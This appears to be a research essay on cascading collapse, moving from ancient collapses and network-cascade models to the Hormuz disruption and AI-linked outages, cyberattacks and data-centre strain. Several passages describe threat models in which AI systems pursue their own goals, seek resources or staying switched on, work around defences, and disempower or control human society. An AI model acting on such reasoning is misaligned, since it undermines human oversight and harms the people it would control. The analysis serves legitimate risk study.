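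Careful people who differ moderately on each link can differ widely on the outcome, as some invented figures show. Suppose the trigger has happened, and each of the five later links has a 50 per cent chance once the one before it has occurred. The chance of reaching the end is then 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. If each link has a 90 per cent chance, the result is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. This calculation covers only one route to disaster, and other routes would add to the total. One weakness can also affect several links, as distrust does in Kasirzadeh's scenario, so an estimate for one link has to take account of what went wrong earlier.

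Many of the AI failures that researchers describe do not establish the third link, spread. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) give the example of a widely used language model whose biased answers distort hiring, lending and content moderation, and they write that the errors propagate across these sectors. But the employer and the lender go wrong because both rely on the same faulty model, not because one's errors caused the other's. Models that fail together because their developers trained them on similar data also share a common cause. A cascade would begin if, say, the bad loans bankrupted a lender and its failure then brought down a supplier.

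Hacker and colleagues are more persuasive about where to look for such failures. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Hacker and colleagues point out that this threshold could miss a small model on which a power grid or hospital system depends. Similarly, in the Bronze Age model of Linkov and colleagues, the damage depended on which states failed.

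The evidence for some links in a chain can be stronger than for others. At Ugarit, archaeologists can show the attack, the damage and the failure to rebuild, but not that the city's fall brought down other states. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the evidence is weakest for failed recovery. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, treat most catastrophes, even ones that affect a tenth of humanity, as recoverable. They call permanent collapse possible but extremely unlikely, though only in a footnote that relies on one earlier work.

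Gradual disempowerment requires a different sequence of steps, which Sienicki and Sienicki also set out. People hand important decisions to AI, lose real influence, and then lose any practical way to get it back. People already delegate decisions to AI, but this is harmless while they can still overrule or replace the system, so the argument depends on the two later steps. Rentier states are some evidence that people can lose real influence. For the claim that they could not practically regain it, Kulveit and colleagues rely mainly on reasoning about future AI, because no past state could do without people altogether.

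### Whether ancient cases transfer to AI

People who fear collapse look at the Bronze Age or Rome, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at electrification. This choice of history determines much of what each side concludes. We can learn little about what an attacker could do to a power grid from how slowly factories installed electric motors, or about how fast a hospital will adopt new software from burned palaces.

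The best reason to use ancient cases is that some mechanisms of collapse do not depend on technology. A government that cannot pay its soldiers and officials will lose many of them, whether it collects taxes in grain or by bank transfer. A city that relies on distant suppliers runs short when deliveries stop. Ugarit sent its ships and troops to help its overlord and then had too few to defend itself. A country that lent its best cybersecurity teams to an ally could leave itself short of defenders in the same way.

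The ancient record is not enough to estimate how likely a collapse is. Few cases are well studied, their dates are uncertain, and researchers have concentrated on the famous failures. Even the study of 324 ageing states does not give a rate of collapse, because a state can end without its society collapsing.

Software failures can spread much faster than ancient food shortages did, but they can also be repaired faster. A drought took years to empty the granaries, while a software fault can stop thousands of firms within minutes, before anyone can intervene. A corrected program can also reach those firms quickly, whereas nobody could bring back a lost harvest.

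When the Hittite Empire fell, Egypt and Assyria survived, and people could move to places that still had food. A worldwide failure might leave no such places. This difference in scale supports Kasirzadeh's claim that past recoveries do not guarantee another one. It also means that past collapses cannot show that the next one would be permanent.

Modern governments can look up how earlier empires fell and simulate the loss of a trading partner, neither of which a Hittite king could do. They can also measure how much food and fuel they hold. This knowledge is a real advantage, although governments do not always act on it, as Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint about neglected defences shows.

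AI systems may act on goals of their own, which is the hardest difference to allow for. Unlike a drought, which is unaffected by how much grain a king stores, a capable AI system might look for a way around each defence. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that extra resources, or staying switched on, could help such a system achieve many different goals. They add that this does not mean every capable system would seek power.

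Human invaders are the closest ancient comparison to an AI system because they could also adapt. But conquerors usually wanted living subjects who would farm and pay taxes, and an AI system might not. It would still need electricity, chips and repairs, so until it could provide these without people, it would have a reason to keep the power grid running. A system that understood this might try to control a society rather than destroy it, and the result would be closer to disempowerment than to collapse.

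Archaeology gives people studying AI risk good reason to ask what would happen if a government lost its revenue and its outside supplies at the same time, and to test the loss of several partners together. It also gives them reason to require evidence of the order in which failures happened before calling them a cascade. It does not support the claim that modern society must collapse because earlier ones did, or any estimate of when. Better evidence about AI systems that pursue their own goals will come from testing those systems and the defences around them.

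## Whether connections absorb shocks or spread them

Ugarit's links with its neighbours brought it food during a famine, but later left it without its army and fleet when raiders came. Researchers who study banks and power grids have explained why the same links can help at one time and do harm at another. Much depends on whether a shock is larger than the combined reserves of everyone who shares it. It also matters whether a link serves as a backup or is something a member cannot do without.

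### Why dense links absorb small losses and spread large ones

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) models banks that lend to one another. Each bank also owes money to outsiders, such as depositors, workers and the tax authorities, and must pay them first. When a bad investment makes one bank default, the banks that lent to it share the loss. If there are many of them, each bears only a small part, but a large enough loss can make them all default.

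In a hypothetical group of five firms, one fails and passes on a loss. Each of the other four can absorb up to 3 units of loss. A firm that receives more than that fails and passes on the excess.

| How the firms are linked | Further failures, loss of 10 | Further failures, loss of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm to every other | 0 | 4 |
| In a ring | 3 | 4 |
| Only in pairs | 1 | 1 |

If one firm passes on a loss of 10 and all the firms are linked to each other, each of the other four receives 2.5 and survives. In a ring, the next firm receives the whole 10, fails and passes on 7. The second then fails and passes on 4, the third fails and passes on 1, and the fourth survives. In a pair, the partner receives the whole 10 and fails, and outsiders bear the remaining 7.

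With a loss of 16, each firm in the fully linked group receives 4, so all four fail. All four also fail in the ring, where they receive 16, 13, 10 and 7. The pair still loses only one more firm, but outsiders now bear 13.

The fully linked group tips at 12, because four firms can absorb 3 each. At 12 nobody else fails, and just above 12 everybody does. In the paper the critical size of the original shock is

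ε* = n(a − v)

where n is the number of banks and a − v is what each has left after paying its outside creditors. For five firms with 3 to spare this gives 15. The firm that suffers the shock absorbs 3 itself and passes on 12.

Acemoglu and colleagues also define a distance between banks that accounts for all three rows of the table. The distance from bank i to the stricken bank j is

m_ij = 1 + Σ (y_ik / y) m_kj

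where y_ik / y is the share of bank i's lending that went to bank k, and the sum leaves out j. In the ring, the other four firms are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. In the fully linked group all four are at distance 4. In the example, a firm fails when the loss passed on is more than three times its distance. A loss of 10 therefore reaches the three nearest firms in the ring and none in the full group, while a loss of 16 reaches everyone in both. Firms outside the stricken pair have no link to it, so no loss can reach them.

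Separate groups protect the firms but do not eliminate the loss. If the outsiders are households that lose their savings, the damage has moved to people who are not included in the count of failed firms.

The best network therefore depends on which shocks are coming, and bankers and governments have to choose before they know. According to the survey *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), full and equal links between banks are safest if shocks are mostly small, and no links are best if large shocks are likely.

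The result also depends on banks having a breaking point. If banks passed losses along in proportion, a ring would be as stable as any other regular arrangement. Many services that matter in a collapse have breaking points too. A garrison can live on short rations for a while, but without any food the soldiers leave.

### Networks that need one another

Cities rely on several networks at once, and each may need the others to work. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled two networks of equal size. Every member of one needs a particular partner in the other, as a power station needs a control computer and the computer needs electricity. A member works only if its partner works and if it is still connected to the main body of its own network. Failure then goes back and forth:

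1. Some members of network A fail at random, and their partners in B fail with them.
2. These losses cut other members of A off from the main body. They fail, and so do their partners in B.
3. The new gaps in B isolate more of its members, whose partners in A then fail.
4. This continues until no more members become isolated or nothing is left.

Suppose members have four links on average within their own network. A single random network can then lose almost 75 per cent of its members before its main body, which shrinks gradually, disappears. By the formulas of Buldyrev and colleagues, two such networks that depend on each other break down completely after an initial loss of about 39 per cent. At that point, the share of members still working drops abruptly from about 31 per cent to practically none. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) draws the same contrast between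 the gradual decline of a single network and the abrupt failure of interdependent ones.

Hubs normally help a network survive random failures. But in the paired model, networks with a few large hubs and many poorly connected members are more fragile, because a hub may depend on a partner with hardly any links of its own.

The model is a worst case, since no member has a spare partner or any reserves. A hospital with a generator would not fail the moment its power station did. If engineers restored the power before the generator ran out of fuel, the chain of failures would stop there.

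Links between networks can also relieve overloads. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, simulated overloads in two networks of 2,000 members each. They added load one unit at a time to random members. An overloaded member passed one unit to each neighbour, which might then overflow too. Most of these cascades were small, but a few were enormous.

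The researchers then varied the share of members with a link to the other network. As it rose from 0.1 to about 7.5 per cent, the chance of a cascade that overwhelmed more than half of one network fell by 70 per cent, because the other network took some of the excess load. Beyond that, the risk rose again because the extra links let in overloads from the other network and increased the total load the two networks carried.

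As links between the two networks increased, the largest cascades across the whole system grew, even while each network was becoming safer on its own. These cascades did not grow significantly when the team moved existing links instead of adding new ones, so the main cause was the extra load that new links added. Two grid owners might also disagree about how many links to build. In one test, the network with less capacity was safest when about 5 per cent of members had outside links, and the one with more capacity was safest at about 30 per cent.

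Simulations of two real power grids in the south-eastern United States gave similar results, although the model ignores the physics of how electricity flows. The 7.5 per cent figure comes from one simulated network and is not a target for engineers. The more general finding is that the risk of large failures was lowest with some links, but fewer than the maximum possible.

The two models reach different conclusions about links because links serve different functions in them. In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, a node needs its link to the other network to keep working, while in the model of Brummitt and colleagues, a link lets one network pass excess load to the other. In the Bronze Age model of Linkov and colleagues, a trading partner is partly a backup, since a kingdom can lose most of its partners and survive. Counting a kingdom's links isn't enough to tell whether they protect it,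 because a second source of tin makes it safer, but needing a second essential metal from another distant supplier makes it more vulnerable.

### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow reached a gloomier conclusion from studying industrial accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are tightly coupled and whose parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled system, the links have so little slack or delay that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

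His main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In 1979 pumps that supplied cooling water stopped, and a relief valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. They thought the cooling system held too much water, so they cut the emergency supply. Part of the reactor core melted, even though each fault was manageable on its own.

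Perrow thought the obvious remedies conflict. Unforeseen faults require people on the spot who are free to improvise, but tight coupling requires strict central control so that everyone reacts at once. Extra safety devices also add parts that can interact in new ways.

Many tightly coupled systems nevertheless run safely for years. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied air traffic control and the flight decks of American aircraft carriers. They found constant training, backups for essential tasks and a habit of reporting mistakes. In an emergency, the person who knew most took charge, whatever their rank. So an organisation can be centralised on ordinary days and flexible in a crisis, a combination Perrow had thought very difficult.

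A good record does not settle the question, because a rare disaster may not have happened yet. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found many close calls in the handling of American nuclear weapons, although there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. Perrow's theory is also open to criticism because he offered no precise measure of coupling, so once a system has failed, it is easy to decide that it was tightly coupled.

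The example of the aircraft carriers is encouraging for a single organisation that can rehearse its emergencies, but trade between countries has no common commander and no drills. AI could make that trade more tightly coupled if firms let software agents order goods and move money without waiting for approval. Firms could keep some slack by requiring pauses, as stock exchanges did after the Flash Crash.

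### Maya trade before the inland cities emptied

The Maya had no metal tools and made sharp blades from obsidian, a volcanic glass. The chemistry of a blade shows which volcanic source it came from, so archaeologists can use obsidian to follow changes in the Maya trading network.

Golitko, Meierhoff and colleagues (2012), in *Complexities of collapse*, compared obsidian from 121 Maya sites. They reasoned that places that used the same sources in similar proportions had probably obtained obsidian through the same routes. Their similarity score starts at 200 and falls by the difference in each source's percentage. If one town took 80 per cent of its obsidian from one source and 20 per cent from another, and a second town took half from each, the differences are 30 and 30, so the score is 140.

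Until about 800 CE, obsidian mostly travelled inland along rivers, through what is now northern Guatemala and neighbouring areas. After that, more went by canoe around the Yucatán peninsula. Coastal centres in Belize and northern Yucatán prospered while the inland cities declined.

The coastal route had begun to grow long before then. *Procurement and Distribution of Pre-Hispanic Mesoamerican Obsidian 900 BC–AD 1520* (Golitko and Feinman 2014) reports that obsidian from Ixtepeque, in the Guatemalan highlands, was already spreading along the Belizean coast between 300 and 600 CE. People abandoned most of the large inland cities only after about 780.

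War also changed the inland routes. According to Chase, Chase and Chase (2025), in *Ancient Maya economics*, one route from the highlands to Tikal went out of use after the rival city of Caracol attacked Tikal in 562. Another river route, which Caracol probably controlled, then carried goods across the region until around 800. The inland cities lost an important route but lasted two more centuries after the attack.

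Tikal may have had a more dangerous dependence on imported maize. Chase and colleagues think its population had outgrown its farmland, and that canoes brought maize from the wetland fields of northern Belize in the rainy season. Dried maize keeps for about three years, so stores could have covered a short interruption but not a permanent one. Losing these shipments would have mattered far more than a shortage of blades, but nobody has shown when they stopped.

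In a Field Museum press release, *Study reveals trade patterns for crucial substance played key role* (2012), Gary Feinman, one of the researchers, called the change in trade "instrumental in prompting" the collapse of the Maya cities. Maya rulers drew power from controlling obsidian and giving it to allies, so they would have lost influence as the obsidian trade moved to the coast. Feinman added that some centres that flourished after the collapse were in the driest parts of the region, which counts against drought as the only cause.

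The study did not investigate why the routes moved. Feinman suggested that fighting had made the rivers unsafe, or that larger canoes had made sea transport more efficient. If fighting was the reason, it may also have harmed the cities directly, making it a common cause of their decline and the decline in their trade. The loss of trade would be a more independent cause of the cities' decline if larger canoes were the reason.

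The dates are too coarse to show whether trade shifted before people abandoned the inland cities. Golitko and Feinman group the later finds into blocks of 300 years, and the block from 600 to 900 CE contains both the height of many of these cities and their abandonment. They also attribute weaker trade along the Pacific coast partly to people leaving the Maya lowlands, which would mean that decline changed trade. Lost trade could have driven people away, and their departure could then have reduced trade further. The early growth of the coastal route is the best evidence that part of the shift in trade came first.

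The scores also measure where obsidian came from, not how much arrived, so a city whose supply fell by half would look unchanged if its mix of sources stayed the same.

Golitko and Feinman then extended the analysis to 242 sites, from central Mexico to Central America. For each period they found the highest score at which almost all the sites still formed one network, so a higher figure means a more tightly connected region:

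| Period (CE) | Score |
|---|---|
| 300–600 | 55 |
| 600–900 | 72 |
| 900–1200 | 49 |
| 1200–1520 | 94 |

The figure for 600 to 900 leaves out two outlying areas. The region became more connected during the centuries when the inland Maya cities emptied, and then it lost some of those connections. A large shock spreading through dense links would produce this pattern, but so would the loss of many trading partners for unrelated reasons.

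One later break looks more like the loss of a critical node. After 900, the only significant link between the eastern and western halves of the region ran through Isla Cerritos, an island associated with the city of Chichén Itzá. People had largely abandoned Chichén Itzá by about 1000, and the obsidian network may then have split in two for a time. Between 1200 and 1520, traders were again using a Pacific route that had been little used for centuries.

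### The Iran war and the Strait of Hormuz

A war has recently tested a modern trading network in a similar way. Fighting between Iran, the United States and Israel began in late February 2026 and disrupted the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. According to Global Issues' *Strait of Hormuz disruption hits energy, fertilizer and industrial trade* (2026), the strait normally carries about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade and a third of all traded urea, a nitrogen fertiliser. Natural gas exports had fallen by 95 per cent, according to early data. Higher transport and insurance costs affected trade far beyond the region.

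Gas was harder to reroute than oil. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can pipe some of their oil to ports outside the strait, but ships carrying liquefied gas from Qatar have no other way to reach the ocean.

The closure could affect food supplies in two ways. It stopped ships from carrying fertiliser out of the Gulf, and it threatened producers elsewhere that make urea from natural gas. The blocked ships are a shared cause of shortages in many countries, while a factory that closes because gas has become too expensive, and then leaves farmers without fertiliser, is part of a cascade. IFDC, which works on fertiliser supply, complained in *How the Strait of Hormuz Crisis Is Threatening Global Food Security* (2026) that discussions of the strait almost always centred on oil.

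Fertiliser shipments fluctuated. In late June, Maritime Logistics Professional's *Fertilizer Exports Ramp Up Through Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that they were picking up after an interim deal to end the war. In July, Bhowmik's *Middle East crisis* (2026) reported that the World Trade Organization still considered the fertiliser trade "severely disrupted". The strait remained closed in September, when IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026) described "a mixed picture for global prices and supplies". At the end of October, Rahman's *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies* (2026) reported warnings of smaller harvests and rising food prices.

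EconoTimes' *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks* (2026) cites an estimate by the data company S&P Global that 29 per cent of the world's urea trade is exposed to the strait. If urea exports fell by the same 70 per cent as the region's fertiliser exports overall, about a fifth of traded urea was missing. The other four-fifths could still move, and many countries make much of their own urea. Other suppliers would find it harder to replace sulphur, which factories use to make phosphate fertiliser, because nearly half of the sulphur trade is exposed.

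Some farmers will have bought their fertiliser for the 2026 harvest before the war, and a shortage late in the year affects the next crop. This delay gives governments and traders months to find other supplies, so fertiliser and food supplies are loosely coupled. The 2026 harvest therefore cannot show whether they succeeded, although EconoTimes reports that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization expected it to be the second-largest cereal harvest on record.

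Trade also distributes shortages unequally, so some countries can go without even when world supply looks adequate. The five firms in the example had equal reserves, but when fertiliser is scarce, rich buyers can outbid poor ones. By November, a senior official was warning that shortages could push 45 million people into severe food insecurity, according to Gulf News' *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

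Substitutes can also create new dependence. After Russia cut pipeline gas to Europe in 2022, European countries bought more liquefied gas by sea, some of it from Qatar. This helped them through the shortage but left them more exposed to trouble at Hormuz four years later.

A second shock may arrive before supplies recover. In October, American forecasters put the chance of a historically strong El Niño by the end of the year at 83 per cent, EconoTimes reported. El Niño, a warming of the Pacific, often brings drought to parts of Asia and southern Africa. The same grain stocks would have to make up for harvests lost to poor rains and to too little fertiliser in 2027, and they might not cover both shortages even if they could cover either one alone.

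## AI failures and attacks that could interrupt power, trade and food

A loss of electricity can interrupt food supplies within days, because fuel pumps, warehouses, tills and card payments all stop together, whereas a fertiliser shortage takes most of a year to become a food shortage. AI could contribute to a power loss through a fault in a model or online service that many organisations share, cyberattacks that AI makes easier, or the strain its data centres put on power grids. Recent outages and blackouts help show how far each kind of failure would spread and how long repairs would take.

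### Faults in shared software and AI models

When thousands of organisations run the same program, one mistake in it can stop them all. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that used its protection software. According to the company's analysis, the update made the program try to read 21 items of data when it had received only 20, which crashed both the program and Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers failed. These were fewer than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but they included many at airlines, hospitals and banks.

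CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. A software fix can spread as fast as the fault only if the affected computers still work, and many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download one. Staff had to repair those machines one at a time, and it took about ten days to get 99 per cent of the crashed computers running again.

Nearly all these failures had a common cause, and computers that ran other operating systems kept working normally. But some damage spread. Delta Air Lines lost track of where its crews were and cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

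Cloud services, which rent out computing and storage over the internet, can fail in a similar way. In October 2025, two automated programs at Amazon Web Services interfered with each other and deleted the internet address of a major database in Virginia. According to Amazon's account, engineers restored the database in under three hours. Other services that relied on it had built up a backlog by then and took about twelve more hours to recover, so most of the delay in this small cascade came from the later failures.

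A shared AI model could fail by stopping or by giving wrong answers. If it stops, users notice at once and can switch to another model or, if they still have the staff, do the work by hand. Wrong answers may be worse. If an update made the agents that order stock for supermarkets slightly underestimate demand, the error might continue for days before anyone traced it to the model.

Using different AI models would not prevent every failure. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a hypothetical power grid on which AI agents trade electricity. In one scenario, the agents copy one another's trades and make prices swing. In another, the agents differ, but their reactions to each other make the market chaotic. The paper gives no case of such agents causing a blackout.

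The simplest protection is to send an update to a few users first and keep the old version ready. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases after its failure. These precautions should limit a fault in a shared model to hours. Judging by the CrowdStrike case, it would otherwise last days for most users and longer for those with few technicians.

### AI-assisted cyberattacks

The best-documented attacks on essential supplies came before today's AI. In December 2015 attackers took over computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers went to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours. The companies' control centres were still not fully working two months later, but homes had electricity because workers could run the grid without the automation.

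Attacks on business computers can also stop physical deliveries. In May 2021 criminals locked data belonging to Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US east coast. The company shut the pipeline for five days as a precaution, and anxious drivers emptied many filling stations. In June 2025 an attack on United Natural Foods, a large US food wholesaler, disrupted deliveries for about three weeks. Some shops had bare shelves, and others bought from different wholesalers.

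These attacks stayed limited partly because companies use different equipment, and intruders need time to learn how each one works. AI could reduce that work and let a small group attack many companies at once. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's model Claude for 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The group was trying to steal information, and shutting down a power company would require more knowledge of its machinery than that.

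AI became much better at hacking in 2026. In April Anthropic limited a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, so that they could use it to secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less sure how much the model helped in finding them.

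Defenders have used AI to find serious flaws too. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes two such flaws found recently, one in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and the other in Java, which many big companies rely on. In each case, organisations had to install a patch before criminals could use the flaw.

Publishing a patch shows attackers what was wrong, so defenders have to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. According to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, Google has found hackers using AI to work backwards from patches to the flaws they correct. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told them that AI is still better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them. If he is right, AI currently helps attackers more than defenders in the days after a patch is released, when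 many computers still lack it.

A weakness in cryptography would be harder to repair than an ordinary bug. Cryptography keeps bank payments secret and lets a computer check that an update really comes from its maker. If that check failed, a forged update might look genuine, so companies could not safely send out repairs over the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI have told the US government about weaknesses they found in cryptography. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but the findings are a reason to prepare replacement cryptography.

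How long a disruption lasts depends largely on whether people can work without the affected computers. Engineers can operate many switches and valves by hand, which limits a power cut to hours. A wholesaler that has lost its records of orders and stock may need weeks to recover. Recovery is faster when organisations keep office work and machinery on separate networks, store copies of data where intruders cannot reach them, and practise manual operation.

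### The outages of November 2026

Patching in a hurry can itself cause failures. In November 2026 several large American organisations lost important systems within a week. Grantham-Philips and colleagues list these among others:

| Date | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft email and office services | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
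| 13 November | Air traffic communications | A malfunction in the government's network |
| 16 November | Payments at the bank JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and music service | An internal update |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance, according to the agency |

The government and the companies said they had found no sign that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Microsoft also said that AI had not caused its failure.

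Some officials and executives nevertheless blame recent failures on patches for flaws that AI had found. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the NSA's systems failed to restart properly after it patched the PHP flaw. Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, reported that Brian Moynihan, the head of Bank of America, also blamed recent tech outages at banks on rapid security patching prompted by AI.

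The evidence that such patches caused the whole cluster is weaker. The claim came from a *Washington Sun* article, and Tangermann (2026) repeated it in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) found that the article relied on three anonymous sources and conflicted with official explanations. Moynihan spoke on the record six days later, which strengthens the case for some banks, but he does not speak for JPMorgan Chase. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) quotes a columnist who thinks the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence" but expects outages to become routine.

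Early inquiries into the air traffic failure pointed to a contractor who was updating old equipment at a remote site, according to Berger and Rose's *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (2026). EconoTimes' *FAA Suspends Telecom Upgrade Tied to Nov. 13 U.S. Ground Stop* (2026) reports that one router sent more than 1,000 connection requests every four to five seconds during the work. The flood of data disrupted communications at 17 control centres. Officials grounded aircraft nationwide for more than four hours, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

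One faulty device spread damage through a whole network, but the failure did not bring down the banks or the power grid. The clearest effect beyond the failed systems came from public anxiety. Mion (2026) reports in *Walmart shoppers stocked up on emergency supplies after series of tech outages* that customers bought extra propane, bottled water and camping gear. Deliveries continued, so the shops could restock. If deliveries were interrupted, the same behaviour would empty shelves sooner.

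Organisations need to test patches on copies of their systems and be able to undo a bad one, which is difficult with old equipment. Patching more slowly is not enough to remove the risk of a bad patch, because it gives attackers more time. In *‘What the hell is going on?’*, Geller (2026) expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing computers as AI keeps finding serious flaws in them.

### How Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025

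On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal had Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. AI did not cause it, but engineers' detailed records show how fast a cascade can cross a power grid and where it can stop. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found no single cause.

The trouble began with voltage, which is comparable to the pressure in a water pipe. Lightly loaded power lines push the voltage up, and power stations can help to hold it down. That day it rose out of control in four steps:

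1. Around noon, power swung back and forth across the European grid. The Spanish and French operators calmed the swings, but their measures left some lines carrying less power, so the voltage rose.
2. Many solar and wind plants in Spain had settings that did not respond to voltage, and some conventional plants did less than the rules required. Staff had to switch on the main voltage-lowering devices by hand. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of that equipment's capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.
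3. High voltage made generators disconnect to protect themselves. Those generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more disconnected. Spain lost 355 megawatts at 12:32:57, another 727 at 12:33:16 and another 928 one second later.
4. At 12:33:21 the main lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

The lines to France and Morocco disconnected only 24 seconds after the first 355 megawatts were lost, a clear example of tight coupling. Automatic systems cut off some customers, which helps when a grid is short of power but could not stop a failure caused by high voltage.

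All of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, and part of south-west France lost it briefly. The rest of Europe had no significant disturbance, because the Iberian grid separated from it automatically. Ten minutes later, the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, used the link to France to restart a substation at Hernani, near the border, and rebuilt the grid from there and other points (Red Eléctrica, 2025). Some power stations meant to start without outside electricity failed to, according to heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. The operators still restored the Portuguese grid in about 12 hours and the Spanish one in about 16. By seven the next morning, Spain was meeting 99.95 per cent of demand.

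### Strain from AI data centres

Data centres can strain a grid by using too much power or by suddenly using none. In the first case, demand grows faster than utilities build power stations and lines. Operators can usually predict a shortage, and as a last resort they cut off one district after another for a few hours each. Such cuts could return on every very hot or cold day until utilities add more capacity.

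Sudden disconnection gives less warning. On 10 July 2024, a faulty part on a power line in northern Virginia caused six short drops in voltage within 82 seconds. About 60 data centres switched to their own batteries and generators, which removed some 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid almost at once (North American Electric Reliability Corporation, 2025). Many of the centres had protective equipment that disconnects the building after three voltage drops in a minute, and staff must then reconnect it by hand.

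The fall in demand raised voltage and frequency. Operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that had been supporting it, and no blackout followed. The data centres took hours to return to the grid. The incident began with a common cause, the repeated voltage drops. It might have become a cascade if the high voltage had made power stations disconnect, as it did in Spain nine months later.

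The danger depends on how much demand the grid loses at once and how much it can safely lose. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has estimated that it could lose about 2,600 megawatts of demand at once before the frequency rose dangerously. Developers are planning single sites of 1,000 megawatts, so three of them reacting to the same fault could exceed that limit. The risk is likely to grow with AI. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey projection that AI could use about 70 per cent of data-centre capacity by 2030.

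This route has known engineering solutions. Data centres can stay connected through brief voltage drops and return to the grid in stages. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires large new electricity users to let the grid operator disconnect them in an emergency. If these measures failed, a blackout might last about as long as the Iberian one, because equipment normally switches itself off at high voltage before it is damaged.

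### From a power cut to empty shelves

Suppose a whole country loses power at midday and cannot restart its grid. *What Happens During a Blackout* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2011) examined a similar case for the German parliament: a blackout of at least two weeks across several German states. Shorter real blackouts provide evidence for the first day.

In the first hour of a blackout, trains and lifts stop and traffic lights go out. During Spain's 2025 blackout, rescuers helped about 35,000 railway passengers. Shops without backup power cannot take card payments, and most cash machines stop. Filling stations cannot pump fuel from their underground tanks. Petermann and colleagues expect calls to overload many mobile phone masts within minutes, and others to stop when their small batteries run out.

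**The rest of the first day.** Food in household refrigerators becomes unsafe after about four hours without power. On some farms, animals die within hours because the ventilation in large sheds stops. Hospitals run on generators and cancel routine work. Places that water can reach by flowing downhill keep their supply, but upper floors and areas that depend on pumps lose it.

In December 2015, a flooded substation cut off power to about 61,000 homes and businesses in Lancaster, in north-west England. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Living without electricity* (2016) found that people lost mobile phones, the internet and most other ways of finding out what was happening. A local radio station with a generator became an important source of news. The power was off for little more than a day, so the city did not experience the later effects of a longer outage.

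From day two to day four, freezers thaw and generators need more diesel. Hospitals, water companies and phone companies compete for the tankers that are still running, and drivers are harder to contact. Shops that open can accept only cash, which customers are running out of. The electricity and diesel supplies now depend on each other, because repair crews need fuel and the normal fuel system needs power.

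By the end of the first week, shops run out of many foods because customers have bought more than usual and few lorries have arrived. Petermann and colleagues thought that after a few days the authorities would be unable to supply everyone with essential goods. Without pumps and treatment works, sewage can back up and disease becomes more likely.

From the second week, officials have to choose who gets fuel, water and food, and deliver them without normal ordering and payment systems. By the third week, a city could resemble Istanbul in 1918 as Casson described it, with services failing because there is no one to run them. Whether this becomes a collapse depends on whether the government can still organise relief and pay or feed the people doing the work.

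Many places would still have food and fuel. The figures below come from the US Department of Agriculture, European Union electricity rules, the European Commission, the Joint Commission (which accredits American hospitals), the International Energy Agency and the Swiss government.

| Reserve | How long it should last |
|---|---|
| Food in a closed refrigerator | 4 hours |
| Backup power for grid control rooms and key substations in the EU | At least 24 hours |
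| Food in a full, closed freezer | 48 hours |
| Supplies the European Commission advises households to keep | 72 hours |
| Period an American hospital must plan to manage without outside help | 96 hours |
| Minimum oil stocks in oil-importing members of the International Energy Agency | 90 days of net imports |
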